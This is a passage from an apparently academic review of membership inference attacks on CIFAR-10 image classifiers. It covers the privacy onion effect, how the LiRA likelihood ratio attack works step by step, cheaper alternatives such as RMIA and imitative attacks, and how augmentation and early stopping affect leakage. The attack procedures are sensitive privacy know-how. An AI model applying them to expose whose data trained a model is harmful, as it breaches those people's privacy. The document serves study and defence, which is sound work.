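- A much larger network, WRN-28-10, also kept nearly all of its accuracy without the 30% that ResNet-18 forgot least, so the ranking isn't peculiar to one network.

This matches Feldman's argument, which predicts that unusual images are valuable unless they are simply errors. It is the reverse of the ImageNet result, where removing the easy images did more harm. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has about four times as many training images per class, so more of its easy images are redundant.

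### Adding unusual images on purpose

If unusual images need memorising, they should also be easier for an attacker to detect. Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 images at a time to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and training many models on random subsets. For each added image, they compared the losses of models trained with it (IN) and without it (OUT). Their measure of exposure was

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out),

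where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation in each group. At d = 0 the groups have the same average, while at d = 2 they barely overlap and an attacker can tell them apart from a single model.

Scores for ordinary CIFAR-10 images clustered tightly around 0. Correctly labelled ImageNet images of the same ten classes scored somewhat higher on average. CIFAR-100 images with random labels scored higher still, and CIFAR-10 test images with random labels scored highest.

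How easily a picture can be detected as training data seems to depend mostly on how far its label departs from what the rest of the data would suggest. This would explain why the strangest pictures were not the easiest to detect. A CIFAR-100 picture of a mushroom belongs to none of the ten classes, so a model that hasn't trained on it usually has no firm prediction to overturn. But a model will confidently and correctly classify a certain CIFAR-10 frog without having trained on it, so training on that picture with the label "truck" has to reverse the prediction.

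### The privacy onion effect

If a few unusual images are the most exposed, a developer might delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and attacked them with LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack that judges each image by comparing the target model's output with those of models trained with and without that image. They then deleted the 5,000 images on which the attack succeeded most often, trained new models on subsets of the remaining 45,000, and attacked those models.

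At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 less exposed images. The expected rate after the deletion was therefore 0.1%, but the actual rate was 0.6%. Deletion reduced the overall risk but exposed some images that had been safe. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, where removing one layer uncovers the next.

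They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Measurement error.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical rankings, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.
- **A smaller training set.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack's success nearly unchanged.
- **Spare capacity.** Perhaps deletion freed the network to memorise other images. But when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures, the remaining images stayed exposed.
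- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates from the training set.

Much of the increase in an image's exposure appears to come from removing a small number of other training images. For each of ten images that became much more exposed, the researchers looked for the other training images whose removal most helped the attack. They measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only 25 images chosen this way for each of the ten produced more than half of that increase.

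This fits Feldman's account of small groups. Two similar and unusual images can each help a network classify the other, so its ability to classify either one doesn't depend entirely on having trained on that image. If one is deleted, the network has to memorise the other. An image's exposure therefore depends on the rest of the training set, and an image that a test finds safe may become exposed after other images are removed.

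### Finding exposed images from training records

Training even a few hundred extra models to find the exposed images is impractical for a large network. The developer can instead use the losses that training already calculates repeatedly for every training image. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) ranks images by how much their loss varies during training.

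Their method records each image's loss once per epoch and subtracts the 25th percentile of these values from the 75th. In a 100-epoch run, the loss on an ordinary frog might fall close to 0 within ten epochs, so both percentiles and their difference would be near 0. The loss on an oddly coloured frog might stay around 2 for 60 epochs before the network memorises it, giving a difference of about 2. The final loss is nearly the same for both frogs, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

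To check the ranking, Pollock and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 shadow models and recorded which members it flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They trained every CIFAR target on 25,000 images, to a training accuracy above 99%. The WRN-28-2 reached about 91% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how many of each method's 250 top-ranked images LiRA also flagged.

| Dataset and network | Members LiRA flagged | Top 250 by loss record | Top 250 by final loss |
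|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5.4% | 79% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-2 | 9.7% | 92% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 8.6% | 91% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-2 | 23.9% | 97% | 27% |

Recording the losses added no measurable training time unless it required an extra pass through the data, which added about 20%. The method worked on three related networks with fewer parameters than ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 itself was not tested.

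The method is better at finding some exposed images than at finding all of them. For the WRN-28-2 on CIFAR-10, the top 1,250 images included 39% of those that LiRA flagged. There is also no obvious cut-off below which an image is safe. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a quick warning, but not one who needs to show that nobody is at risk.

### Where memorisation and exposure part

The review *SoK* (2023) notes that heavily memorised examples are usually easier to attack, but that privacy audits measure leakage, not memorisation. Some papers use "memorisation" for both. For example, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%) "highly memorized" because an attack with 256 shadow models could identify them at a false positive rate of 0.01%. This criterion differs from Feldman's score, and the two can disagree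 about which images are memorised.

Feldman's memorisation score depends only on whether models classify an image correctly, while most membership inference attacks use the model's confidence. An image that every model classifies correctly scores 0, even if training on it raises a model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.999. If confidence varies little between training runs, an attacker can easily detect that rise.

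Unusual images are more exposed to membership inference, but less so if the network never fits them well. Pollock and colleagues picked out two groups of 100 images that had a high loss early in training. LiRA flagged 29% of the images in the group whose loss eventually fell to nearly zero, and 12% in the group whose loss stayed fairly high.

The measures also differ in what they average over. A memorisation score summarises many training runs, whereas an attacker usually has one model. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using 150 pairs of ResNet-18 models trained with DP-SGD, a method that limits each example's effect on training and adds random noise. One model in each pair trained on 44,999 CIFAR-10 images, and the other trained on the same images plus a picture of a cat labelled as a deer.

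Adding the mislabelled cat changed the attack's score within pairs by an average of about 4.5 standard errors. But when the attack judged each model separately, it was right about only 154 of the 300, or 51%. A second attack, using an artificial image designed to stand out, produced an average difference of 8.5 standard errors but was even less accurate on single models. DP-SGD's noise makes this an extreme case, but variation between ordinary training runs can hide an image's effect in the same way.

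## The likelihood ratio attack on CIFAR-10 models

Because the loss-threshold attack applies the same cut-off to every image, it found no members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet that Carlini and colleagues trained to 92% test accuracy. They designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to do better by estimating how confident a model would normally be on a given image with and without training on it.

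### Why a single threshold fails

To see how much images differ, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses on four images. How well models did on an image without training on it varied separately from how closely they fitted it after training. Some unusual images had a high loss without training and almost none with it, while some ordinary images kept a noticeable loss even after training.

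Suppose the target model has a loss of 0.05 on two images, a plain photograph of a horse and an oddly angled photograph of a ship. Models that were not trained on these images typically have a loss of 0.04 on the horse and about 3 on the ship. The target model's loss is therefore strong evidence that it was trained on the ship, but almost no evidence that it was trained on the horse. An attack that uses a single loss threshold for all images would classify both the same way.

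Making the loss threshold stricter doesn't help. The images with the lowest losses tend to be the easiest, and training on them changes their losses the least, so a strict threshold selects the images whose losses are the weakest evidence of membership. On the 92% ResNet, the loss-threshold attack did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

This failure did not show in the attack's balanced accuracy of 60%, because balanced accuracy weights missed members and false positives equally. For many attackers, false positives are worse. Someone trying to recover training data can tolerate missing most of it, but false positives directly reduce the value of what they recover. This is another reason to report the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low FPR.

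### How the attack works

LiRA treats membership as a choice between two explanations of the target model: its training set included the image, or it didn't. A result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best way to choose. Among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR flags an image when this ratio is above some threshold:

Λ = p(model | trained with the image) / p(model | trained without it).

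Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a network with millions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with one number, based on its confidence in the image's correct class. This discards information, so the lemma guarantees only the best attack that uses this number, and only if the attacker knows how the number varies between models.

To estimate that variation, the attacker proceeds as follows:

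1. Train shadow models on random halves of the data, which gives every image about as many IN models (trained with it) as OUT models (trained without it).
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the image's correct class, and convert it to the score log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm.
3. Fit one bell curve (a normal distribution) to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. This takes four numbers: a mean and a spread, or standard deviation, for each group.
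4. Calculate the target model's score on the image, and divide the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve.
5. Flag the image as a member if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

Step 2 converts the confidences because they cluster near 0 or 1, which a bell curve cannot describe. The loss is skewed, so it doesn't fit a bell curve well either. The converted score has no upper or lower limit, and Carlini and colleagues found that it roughly follows a bell curve. The conversion also spreads out confidences close to 1, so that 0.9 becomes 2.20, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.999 becomes 6.91.

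The table shows the calculation for two invented images, and the target model has a confidence of 0.999 on both. The height of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ at score s is exp(−(s − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

| | Oddly angled ship | Plain horse |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's score | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| IN scores: mean, spread | 7, 1 | 7, 1 |
| OUT scores: mean, spread | 2, 2 | 6.5, 1 |
| Height of IN curve at 6.91 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
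| Height of OUT curve at 6.91 | 0.0098 | 0.367 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 40 | about 1.1 |

A score of 6.91 is about 40 times as likely if the model trained on the ship image as if it did not. The horse's score is almost equally likely in either case, so LiRA would not flag it at any strict threshold.

When p is very close to 1, rounding errors make 1 − p unreliable. Carlini and colleagues got better results by adding up the confidences of the nine wrong classes instead, but this requires the attacker to see all ten of the target model's confidences.

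### The offline version

The attack described so far is the online version, which needs IN models for every image it tests, so the attacker must train more models to test a new image. The offline version uses only OUT models, which are trained in advance and can then be used to test any number of images. It estimates how often a model that had not trained on the image would score at least as high as the target does. This is about 0.7% of the time for the ship in the table, which suggests that the target trained on it, and about 34% for the horse.

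Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline attack was nearly as strong as the online one, with a TPR of 7.1% at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4%. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, found a much larger difference when they ran the published LiRA code on WRN-28-2 models trained on half of CIFAR-10, with 99.9% training accuracy and 92.4% test accuracy. The offline attack had an AUC of 55% with 127 OUT models, compared with 72% for the online attack with 254 models. They note that two earlier papers, one co-written by Shokri, also reported weaker offline results than the original. The online results are therefore the safer guide to how much LiRA can detect.

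### Results on CIFAR-10

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 models that had 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. Each attack that needed shadow models could use 256 of them.

| Attack | TPR at 0.001% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Classifier trained on shadow-model outputs (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
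| Separate thresholds for each class | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.5% |
| Loss compared with the average OUT loss | 0.1% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Loss compared with the midpoint of the IN and OUT averages | 0.1% | 1.7% | 56.3% |
| Tests only the most unusual 10% of images | 0.0% | 2.2% | 53.5% |
| LiRA, online | 2.2% | 8.4% | 63.8% |

LiRA has a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a test on 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, it would correctly flag about 2,100 members and wrongly flag about 25 non-members, so nearly 99% of the examples it flags would be members. It would still miss more than 90% of the members.

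The earlier attacks support the argument against average measures. The attack with the lowest balanced accuracy, 53.5%, performed best at 0.1% FPR. It was designed to make no confident guesses about ordinary images, which lowered its average. The loss threshold had a higher balanced accuracy but identified no members at that FPR.

The figure at 0.001% FPR is less reliable than the one at 0.1%. An FPR of 0.001% allows one false positive per 100,000 non-members. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack ten times, giving about 250,000 tests of non-members, so the threshold depends on only two or three false positives. A duplicate or mislabelled image could shift it noticeably.

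### What each part contributes

Carlini and colleagues also started with the loss-threshold attack and added LiRA's components one at a time. The figures are true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10.

| Components, added in order | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each image | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Loss replaced by log(p/(1 − p)) | 4.7% | 1.9% |
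| Bell curves fitted to the scores | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several versions of each image tested | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The attack needs a separate threshold for each image. Without this, converting the score and testing several versions of the image raised the TPR to only 0.1%, no better than random guessing. The table does not show the separate effects of converting the score and fitting bell curves to it, because the two steps depend on each other. In the online attack, converting the score added little until the researchers also fitted the bell curves. On other datasets, either step alone often made the attack worse.

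Fitting bell curves to the shadow models' scores lets the attacker estimate the chance of a score more extreme than any those models produced, which is necessary for targeting a very low FPR. A competing attack used the actual scores without assuming a shape, so with 256 shadow models the lowest FPR it can target is one in 256, or about 0.4%. The bell-curve estimate may be wrong if the true distribution has a different shape, but the published TPRs don't rely on it being right, because the researchers know which images are non-members and can count the false positives.

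#### Extra queries

The network usually trains on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, so the attacker can test those copies too. Carlini and colleagues fitted the curves jointly to the scores on all the copies. Most of the benefit came from adding a single mirror image.

| Versions of the image tested | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with its mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
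| 18 (mirrored and shifted) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (every version used in training) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

#### Fewer shadow models

LiRA improved only slowly beyond 64 shadow models but deteriorated quickly with fewer, because the spreads are difficult to estimate. With eight shadow models, the attacker has four OUT scores per image and might easily estimate a spread of 1 when the true value is 2. For the ship in the worked example, that mistake would raise the likelihood ratio from 40 to about 170,000. Similar mistakes would put non-members at the top of the attacker's list.

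When shadow models are few, the attack can estimate one IN spread and one OUT spread for the whole dataset, while keeping separate means for each image. With this change, an attack using 16 shadow models performed nearly as well as the full attack. With 1,024 models, the change slightly lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR, from 8.4% to 7.9%.

### What the attacker must know

LiRA assumes that the attacker has the exact image and its correct label, can read the target model's confidences, and can train similar models on similar data. Carlini and colleagues tested the last assumption by giving the attacker wrong information about how the developer had trained the target. They used 64 shadow models and estimates of spread shared across images.

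The targets were three small convolutional networks and three Wide ResNets (WRNs) of different widths. The attack worked best when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but a similar one, such as a WRN-28-1 for a WRN-28-2 target, worked almost as well. Within each family, larger networks leaked more membership information.

**Optimiser.** On a WRN-28-10, it made little difference whether the attacker guessed the right variant of gradient descent.

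The target model's data augmentation was the most important thing for the attacker to guess correctly. The attacker uses this guess to train the shadow models and to choose which versions of the image to test. Stronger augmentation also made the target harder to attack.

The researchers tested whether overlap between the shadow models' training images and the target's affected the attack. They used CINIC-10, which adds 210,000 ImageNet images of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10, and trained the target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each. The attack was equally successful without any overlap.

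The attack's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates fell when the target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models were trained only on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. Surprisingly, the AUC rose considerably, which Carlini and colleagues did not explain. The AUC alone would therefore suggest that the mismatched data helped the attack.

#### Publicly shared models

The researchers had trained all these target models themselves, perhaps in a way that happened to make them leak more than usual. They therefore also attacked CIFAR-10 models that Huy Phan had shared publicly, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34. Phan had trained these models on all 50,000 official training images, so the only non-members were the 10,000 test images.

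The researchers trained 256 shadow models with Phan's code, each on a random 50,000 of the 60,000 images. Each image had on average 213 IN models and only 43 OUT models, so the researchers again used shared spreads. Against the ResNet-34, the attack had a TPR of about 5% at 0.1% FPR when the shadow models were also ResNet-34s, and about 4% when they were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. The attack worked better on the ResNet-18 than on MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones.

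This is good evidence that LiRA's success does not depend on the researchers' own training choices. The attacker still had the major advantage of knowing the training code. The test may also slightly understate the leakage, because some official test images have near-copies in the training set, and false alarms on those images could force the attacker to use a stricter threshold.

### Cheaper attacks

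LiRA's main drawback is the cost of training shadow models. Several later attacks try to get the same information from fewer models.

#### Predicting a threshold from the image

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) replaces the shadow models with a single regression model. The attacker runs the target model on images known to be non-members and records its scores. The regression model learns to predict, from an image alone, the score that only a small share of similar non-members would exceed. If that share is 0.1%, the attacker flags any image whose score is above the prediction and expects an FPR of about 0.1%.

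The original experiments found the method competitive with shadow-model attacks and sometimes better. But when Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested it on their WRN-28-2 models trained on CIFAR-10, it found only 0.08% of members at 0.01% FPR, while online LiRA with 254 models found 3.39%. The method also takes more computation than it might seem to, because the attacker needs a separate regression model for each FPR and has to train several more to choose its settings. The result was probably weak because the regression model must predict from an image's appearance how a classifier would treat it, whereas shadow models measure this directly.

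#### Comparing the image with other images

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' own attack, RMIA (robust membership inference attack), uses other images as a yardstick. For the image under test, x, it divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of a set of reference models, which play the same part as LiRA's shadow models. It does the same for many other images, z, and then works out

(target's confidence on x / average confidence on x) ÷ (target's confidence on z / average confidence on z).

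The membership score of an image x is the share of comparison images for which this ratio is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more that the attacker sets. Suppose the target's confidence on x is 0.999 and the average is 0.70, so that dividing the first by the second gives 1.43. For a comparison image with confidences of 0.98 and 0.95, the same division gives 1.03. Since 1.43 divided by 1.03 is about 1.4, this image counts towards x's score when γ is 1. If 99.9% of the comparison images count, x scores 0.999, and flagging only images that score at least 0.999 should give an FPR of about 0.1%.

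LiRA needs the mean and spread of the scores, while RMIA needs only an average confidence, which a few models can estimate reasonably well. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) likewise attributes RMIA's advantage with few shadow models to its use of comparison images instead of summary statistics from IN and OUT models. RMIA can also run offline, where it averages over OUT models alone and adjusts the result upwards, because including IN models would normally raise it.

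The next table compares the attacks on the same WRN-28-2 models, averaged over ten targets.

| Reference models | Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 53.2% | 0.48% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 68.6% | 1.19% |
| 4 | LiRA, offline | 54.6% | 0.97% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 67.0% | 1.38% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 71.0% | 2.91% |
| 127 | LiRA, offline | 55.2% | 1.37% |
| 127 | RMIA, offline | 71.7% | 4.18% |
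| 254 | LiRA, online | 72.0% | 3.39% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 72.3% | 4.31% |

RMIA clearly outperforms online LiRA when there are few reference models. With four, RMIA found more than twice as many members. With 254, the AUCs are practically equal, and the difference in TPR is about the size of LiRA's standard deviation between targets (0.86 percentage points).

RMIA also had help that a real attacker might lack. By default, its comparison images were all of the target's other non-members, about 25,000 images. Using fewer makes little difference at low FPRs. In a test with 254 reference models and no altered copies of the images, the TPR at 0.01% FPR was 2.23% with 250 comparison images and 2.26% with 25,000. But the attacker still needs images from the same source that were not in the target's training data.

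Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024) propose a different shortcut in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attack trains one shadow model, one reference model and a small classifier. The classifier's inputs are the target's loss, the difference between that loss and the reference model's, the image's class, and how many similar images there are in the data. The number of similar images helps because a non-member can look like a member if the target was trained on many images like it. Shi and colleagues report performance similar to LiRA's with orders of magnitude less computation.

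#### Imitating the target model

LiRA trains its shadow models without using the target's outputs, although the attacker can query the target freely. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to copy those outputs. These copies vary less than ordinary shadow models, so the attacker needs fewer of them.

The offline version has three stages:

1. Train ten models for 100 epochs to match the target's confidences on the attacker's own images. On CIFAR-10, the correct class and the likeliest wrong class together get about half the weight in this matching, since they reveal most about membership. These copies serve as OUT models.
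2. Train each copy for 20 more epochs in the ordinary way on 100 images from each class, chosen because the target has the lowest loss on them. The results serve as IN models for those images.
3. To test a new image, take the OUT models' average score on it. For the IN average, use the IN models' scores on the chosen images of the same class as a stand-in. Flag the new image if the target's score is much closer to the IN average than to the OUT average.

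The final comparison is (s − OUT average)² − (s − IN average)², where s is the target's score. With the averages from the earlier worked example, this gives about 24 for the ship and 0.16 for the horse. The comparison ignores the spreads, which are hard to estimate well from a small number of models.

Du and colleagues trained their target models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. All the attacks in the table are online versions, in which the attacker can train on the images under test. LiRA used 256 shadow models, RMIA used 128 and the imitative attack used ten. The last three columns show TPR at 0.1% FPR.

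| Network | Training / validation accuracy | LiRA | RMIA | Imitative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% / 90.4% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 3.61% |
| VGG16 | 99.9% / 91.7% | 9.92% | 9.01% | 10.57% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% / 90.2% | 13.03% | 9.73% | 15.89% |

The imitative attack has a modest lead over online LiRA and takes far less computation. On the ResNet-50, it took about 7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while LiRA took 142. The lead was larger offline, where the attacker cannot train on the images under test. On the same network, the imitative attack found 3.42% of members offline and LiRA found 0.94%. Much of the benefit comes from the copying. When Du and colleagues kept the simple final comparison but used ordinary shadow models, the online figure fell from 3.61% to 1.78%.

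The saving in computation applies to an attacker with one target. Imitative models copy one target model, so each new target requires a new set, but one set of LiRA shadow models can be reused for every target trained with the same procedure. After about 20 such targets, LiRA would require no more computation. This matters to researchers, who often attack many models to average out chance variation.

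RMIA did better than LiRA in Zarifzadeh and colleagues' experiments and worse in Du and colleagues'. The two teams used different networks, amounts of training data and numbers of models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show that neither attack is stronger in general. Each team also found its own attack to be the strongest, so an independent comparison under identical conditions would be more convincing than either ranking. LiRA's TPR in the table ranges from 2.6% to 13% across networks with similar accuracy, a much larger difference than that between LiRA and the imitative attack on any one network.

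#### Looking inside the model

LiRA and the attacks above use only the target's outputs. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. The method needs no shadow models. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the image until it produces nearly the same internal activity in the network as the image under test. It then passes this artificial image to an existing attack that uses the gradient, which is how the loss would change if the parameters changed slightly, to infer membership.

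LeakBoost failed on a ResNet-18 with 99.84% training accuracy and 89.47% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 53%, and at 0.1% FPR it found 0.08% of members, slightly fewer than random guessing would. The gradient attack did better on the original images, with an AUC of 58% and a TPR of 0.13% at the same FPR. None of the four other attacks in the comparison found more than 0.13% of members at that FPR, even though they all used the model's internals.

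LeakBoost did far better on other networks. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 3.05% on AlexNet and 2.39% on a small vision transformer, where the other attacks reached at most 0.14%. The transformer result is surprising because that model had not fitted its training set closely, with a training accuracy of only 72.1% and a test accuracy of 67.6%.

Kravchik Taub and colleagues did not run LiRA on these models, so their results cannot show whether access to the parameters helps an attack more than a set of shadow models does. Carlini and colleagues' evidence suggests that parameter access may add little for residual networks. When they added the size of the gradient to LiRA, the AUC rose, but the attack found no more members at low FPRs.

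## How the gap between training and test accuracy relates to leakage

The simplest membership inference attack, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, uses only the model's predicted class. It labels an image a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call this the gap attack because its success depends directly on the generalisation gap. They use it as the baseline that any more sophisticated attack should beat.

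### The correctness attack

The attack is right about a member whenever the model classifies that image correctly, which happens at a rate equal to the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the model makes a mistake, which happens at a rate of 1 minus the test accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

(training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) / 2 = 1/2 + (generalisation gap) / 2.

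For a ResNet-18 with 100% training accuracy and 76.55% test accuracy, the gap is 23.45 points and the formula gives the attack a balanced accuracy of 61.7%. The formula predicts real results closely. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, trained four kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks averaged 100% training accuracy and 69.3% test accuracy, so the formula predicts that the attack would be right 65.35% of the time, and the measured figure was 65.3%.

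A balanced accuracy of 61.7% is a poor indication of whether the attacker can be sure about any one image. The correctness attack flags every member of that ResNet-18's training set, but it also flags 76.55% of the non-members. It has no adjustable threshold, so the attacker cannot reduce false alarms by accepting more missed members.

*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) describes a variant that can be far more dangerous at the same balanced accuracy. The attacker trains a second model without the image in question, and flags the image only if the target classifies it correctly and the second model does not. In the ideal case, the two models make the same mistakes on images that neither has trained on, so the attack never flags a non-member, and the share of members it finds equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

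| Attack on a model with 100% training and 76.55% test accuracy | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness attack | 100% | 76.55% | 61.7% |
| Variant with a second model, ideal case | 23.45% | 0% | 61.7% |

Real models disagree about some images by chance, which produces false alarms, so the second row is a limit and not a forecast.

Attacks that use the model's confidences often do little better than the correctness attack. According to *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021), this is because members and non-members tend to have similar confidences among correctly classified images, and also among misclassified ones. However, the paper found that attacks on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, were more successful and clearly beat the correctness attack. The best attack on the networks in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*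 also beat the correctness attack, by 82.5% to 65.3%.

### Closing the gap with data augmentation

Rahmani and colleagues tested how much leakage at a low false positive rate falls when generalisation improves. They trained ResNet-18 models on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with LiRA. They varied the augmentation and kept the network and training images the same. In the table, CIFAR-Policy is a ready-made set of image alterations designed for CIFAR.

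| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.45 | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.71 | 9.95% |
| Cutout + mirror | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.47 | 4.61% |
| Mirror | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.16 | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.65 | 2.91% |
| Crop | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.49 | 0.73% |
| Crop + cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.52 | 0.63% |
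| Crop + cutout + mirror | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.19 | 0.54% |
| Crop + mirror | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.50 | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.79 | 0.18% |

Using all the techniques together raised test accuracy by more than 12 points and cut the attack's success about a hundredfold. On 30,000 members and 30,000 non-members, with about 30 false alarms each time, the attack would find about 5,870 of the first model's training members and 54 of the last model's, compared with 30 for random guessing.

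*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* supports the general result with four networks and a different set of attacks. Without augmentation, the best attack's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8%. Cropping and mirroring lowered it to 66.9%, and a stronger method that applies two randomly chosen alterations to each image lowered it to 59.9%. The networks' average test accuracy rose from 69.3% without augmentation to 84.1% with cropping and mirroring and 85.2% with the stronger method. Xinlei He and colleagues judged augmentation a better defence than the purpose-built ones they tested, because it reduced leakage and made the models more accurate.

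The drop in Rahmani and colleagues' table may overstate how much augmentation reduces leakage. Carlini and colleagues also cropped and mirrored their training images, and their CIFAR-10 models had almost the same accuracy gap, about 10 points. But those models reached 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, and LiRA found 8.4% of the members. Rahmani and colleagues' crop-and-mirror model reached only 92.93% and 82.43%, and LiRA found 0.33%. Their model had probably not finished fitting its training images. If so, longer training might have raised both its test accuracy and its leakage.

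The model trained with mirroring had a larger gap than the one without augmentation, yet it leaked less than a quarter as much. Mirroring also lowered test accuracy by four points, although it normally raises it. The table has one result per technique and no measure of variation between runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

### Attackers who copy the augmentation

An attacker who knows how the developer augmented the images can train shadow models in the same way. Rahmani and colleagues found that this made the attack up to five times as successful when the target used CIFAR-Policy alone, but less successful when the target used all the techniques together.

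They suggest two reasons for this surprising result. With so many random alterations, the shadow models are trained on very different versions of the images from those the target was trained on. Heavy augmentation may also hide how hard each image is to classify, which LiRA relies on. Neither explanation has been tested separately. At a TPR close to 0.1%, a comparison between two attackers also depends on a few dozen images.

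Rahmani and colleagues conclude that knowing a complex training procedure does not help an attacker. This conclusion is too strong, because a well-informed attacker can still choose whichever shadow models work best. They also do not state which kind of shadow model produced the figures in their augmentation table. If the attacker did not train the shadow models with the same augmentation, the CIFAR-Policy figure could greatly understate the leakage.

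In other experiments, knowing the augmentation helped the attacker. Carlini and colleagues' attacker gained most from guessing the augmentation correctly, on targets trained with up to three augmentation techniques. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed why an attack that ignores augmentation can be misleading. They trained small CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and on copies shifted by a few pixels. With shifts of up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. An attack based on the model's confidence in the original image became weaker, as expected. But an attack that also checked the predictions on shifted copies became stronger, and did better than the confidence attack had done on the model without augmentation.

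The model had overfitted less to the original images but had learned to recognise their shifted copies too. To maximise the effect, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on every shifted copy in every epoch instead of a random selection. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, querying ten altered copies raised an attack's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8% on models trained with cropping and mirroring, but only from 56.0% to 56.9% on those trained with stronger augmentation. Both figures are well below those for models trained without augmentation. Augmentation therefore usually reduces leakage, but by less than an attack using only the original images would suggest.

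### Stopping training early

Rahmani and colleagues also saved one model at six points during training and attacked each version.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
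| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

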